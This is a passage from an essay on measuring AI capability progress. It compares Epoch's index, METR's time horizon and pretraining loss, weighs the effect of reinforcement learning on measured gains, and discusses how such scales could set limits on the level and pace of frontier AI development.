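Both scales indicate that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in Epoch's index to April, after which the best score grew 90% faster, and the change in METR's horizon to October, after which it grew 40% faster. Epoch's index relies on the scores of other models and METR's horizon on human working times, so their agreement seems to support a real change. But the two scales may share an error, which comparing them would not reveal.

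The possible error comes from a change in training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Around 2024 the leading companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, and on reasoning models. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which are also the easiest to put in an automatically scored benchmark. As older tests became too easy, benchmark makers replaced them with harder reasoning problems. Both scales could therefore have recorded a large gain in checkable reasoning as a gain in overall ability.

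The mismatch in the figures is some evidence for this. A sudden change of slope, unlike many claims about pace, does not depend on the choice of scale. Relabelling a scale with any smooth increasing function multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon were two labels for one quantity, they should have shown the same speed-up on the same date, but they show increases of 90% and 40%, six months apart. Errors in fitting the two trends could account for the difference, since the horizons of individual models are so uncertain. Otherwise, the new models' gains must have differed between the two sets of tasks.

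Fithian's flat region, where longer tasks are hardly any harder, could also explain part of METR's change. Steady gains in ability would have made the horizon grow unusually fast while models were crossing that region. Ho and colleagues' fitted relation gives Claude 2 a horizon of about 2 minutes in mid-2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 37 minutes in early 2025. But growth should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and it did not, since Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's horizon in ten weeks.

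A third measure helps to locate the change. Pretraining loss records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the text contains N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave the i-th token a probability pᵢ before seeing it, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

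In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their fit has no break in 2024, but this does not contradict the other two scales, because reinforcement learning does not affect loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

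Figures that oaoage reports from Kaplan's article make the division clearer. The index values are from Anthropic's version.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index values range over 22 points, so nearly all of that gain must have come after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

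The acceleration is therefore probably real for the skills that these benchmarks test, and the way companies trained their models is a plausible cause. It is less certain that the acceleration was as large for other skills. Researchers could check by refitting both scales using only tasks that existed before 2024, although many of these are now too easy to separate the best models. They could also track work that a computer cannot mark, such as judging an argument or editing an essay, with human graders who do not know which model produced it.

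The sharper break in 2026 needs the same scrutiny. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small. Repeating the measurement on other samples would test comparability directly.

### Scale first or theory first

People who want to build the scale first can argue that if measures with different designs rank models in much the same order, they probably respond to a common cause. Researchers can then call that cause "capability", whatever it turns out to be. The argument is stronger when the measures agree over a wider range, because distinct properties can still rise together over a limited one.

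The argument does not guarantee that the common cause is a single number. One model may write better Python and another may translate Latin better, and which is more capable depends on how much each task matters to the user, whereas which of two baths is hotter does not depend on what they are used for. Predicting what a model can do also requires knowing how difficult the task is, as well as how capable the model is, and temperature has no close counterpart to this.

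Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that agreement about order is not enough to show that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Those claims require an interval scale, and Lewis finds none. A model that scores higher on a benchmark is probably better, but a small increase in score can reflect a huge or trivial gain in ability. If the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would change the world, and a later improvement in the success rate might matter much less.

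Epoch's formula stretches small improvements near zero, so that a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, but it does so whether or not the task is important. Lewis's objection holds against any scale meant to measure how much better one model is in general, though it has less force against a scale meant only to predict scores.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want a theory earlier in the process. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass. Fragility is not how often a glass has broken so far but how it would respond to blows of different force. To measure a capability, they would first form a hypothesis about which features of a task cause a model to fail, then measure those features independently of the model, and finally vary them and record how the chance of success changes. They write the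 result as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the task and its setting, and θ for the properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits. A tester could lengthen the numbers until the model got only half the sums right, and report its capability in digits.

By this standard, Epoch's index lacks the essential step, because it infers a benchmark's difficulty from the same scores it is meant to explain. METR's horizon comes closer, since METR times people separately from testing models. But the time a person takes on a task does not cause a model to fail. It is at best an indicator of the cause, and Fithian's flat region suggests that it is a poor one for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

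Voudouris and colleagues require testers to find which features of a task affect a model's performance, but not to know how the model works inside. They compare this with early thermometry, when researchers had to discover which physical quantities reliably tracked heat. The method is clearly workable for arithmetic. For a job such as debugging a large program, Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features to vary. Testers who waited to find out would have no measurements of the work that matters most.

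Hernández-Orallo derives the difficulty of a sequence puzzle from theory, using the information needed to specify its rule rather than test scores, but the result still depends on the reference model. In the classical theory, which uses simple computing machines instead of language models, changing the machine can alter the length of the shortest program only up to a fixed limit. That limit can be large, because it is the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Even if changing the reference model shifted every puzzle's difficulty by the same number of bits, the zero of the scale would move. This would change the ratios between difficulties while preserving the differences, so the claim to a ratio scale depends on everyone using the same reference model.

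The published agreement with other scales is also only in how they rank the models. Hernández-Orallo's test and Epoch's index have a rank correlation of 0.76, which does not depend on how unevenly either scale spaces the models.

### Limits on level and limits on speed

Some uses of a capability scale only require it to rank models. A company can use a ranking to choose the strongest model for a task, and a rule can use one to forbid developers to go beyond a certain level. The rule also needs a mark on the scale that everyone can locate, just as a thermoscope needs a scratch on the glass to show whether a bath is hotter than melting ice.

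OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a proposal of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that AI models get their intelligence mainly from learning to compress text, or equivalently to predict it, and that developers should therefore use perplexity as a shared measure. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a replacement for the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

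Loss has well-defined units, since a drop of 0.01 always saves the same amount of information per token. But equal drops in loss need not produce equal gains in capability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of loss.

A common limit also requires loss to be comparable between companies, and it is not yet. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the terms −ln pᵢ add up to 900 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead would remove this error, but the companies would still have to use the same text,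 and at present each tests on its own code. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their values.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as when Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but index values of 130, 133 and 140. Developers can also change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap on loss would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

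The second drawback is that a developer close to a legal limit would have a strong reason to find the harness, tasks or text that gave the lowest reading. Regnault did not face this problem, because his glassmakers did not care what temperature a thermometer showed. A scale used for regulation has to give consistent readings both when testers vary these conditions at random and when someone chooses them to change the result.

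Limits on the speed of progress also require a scale with equal units. If a rule allowed each new model to exceed the previous one by at most 5 points on Epoch's index, which Epoch estimates is about one doubling of the time horizon, a developer could go from 4 minutes to 8, or from 12 hours to 24. If the rule instead allowed at most four extra hours, a developer could go from 4 minutes to just over 4 hours in one step, an increase that would normally take about three and a half years at one doubling every seven months. But a developer at 12 hours could go only to 16, which is about three months' progress at the same rate. The second rule therefore becomes stricter as models improve, while the first always allows about one doubling. To choose between them, legislators would need to know how the danger grows with the time horizon, which neither scale measures.

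Some proposals avoid capability scales. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among different kinds of work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They need a rule for which activities count, and would rather include too many than too few. Computing power has accepted units, so everyone can agree when one amount is twice another. But the capability gained from a given amount of computing power changes as training methods improve, so a fixed limit on computing power would not hold progress to a fixed rate.
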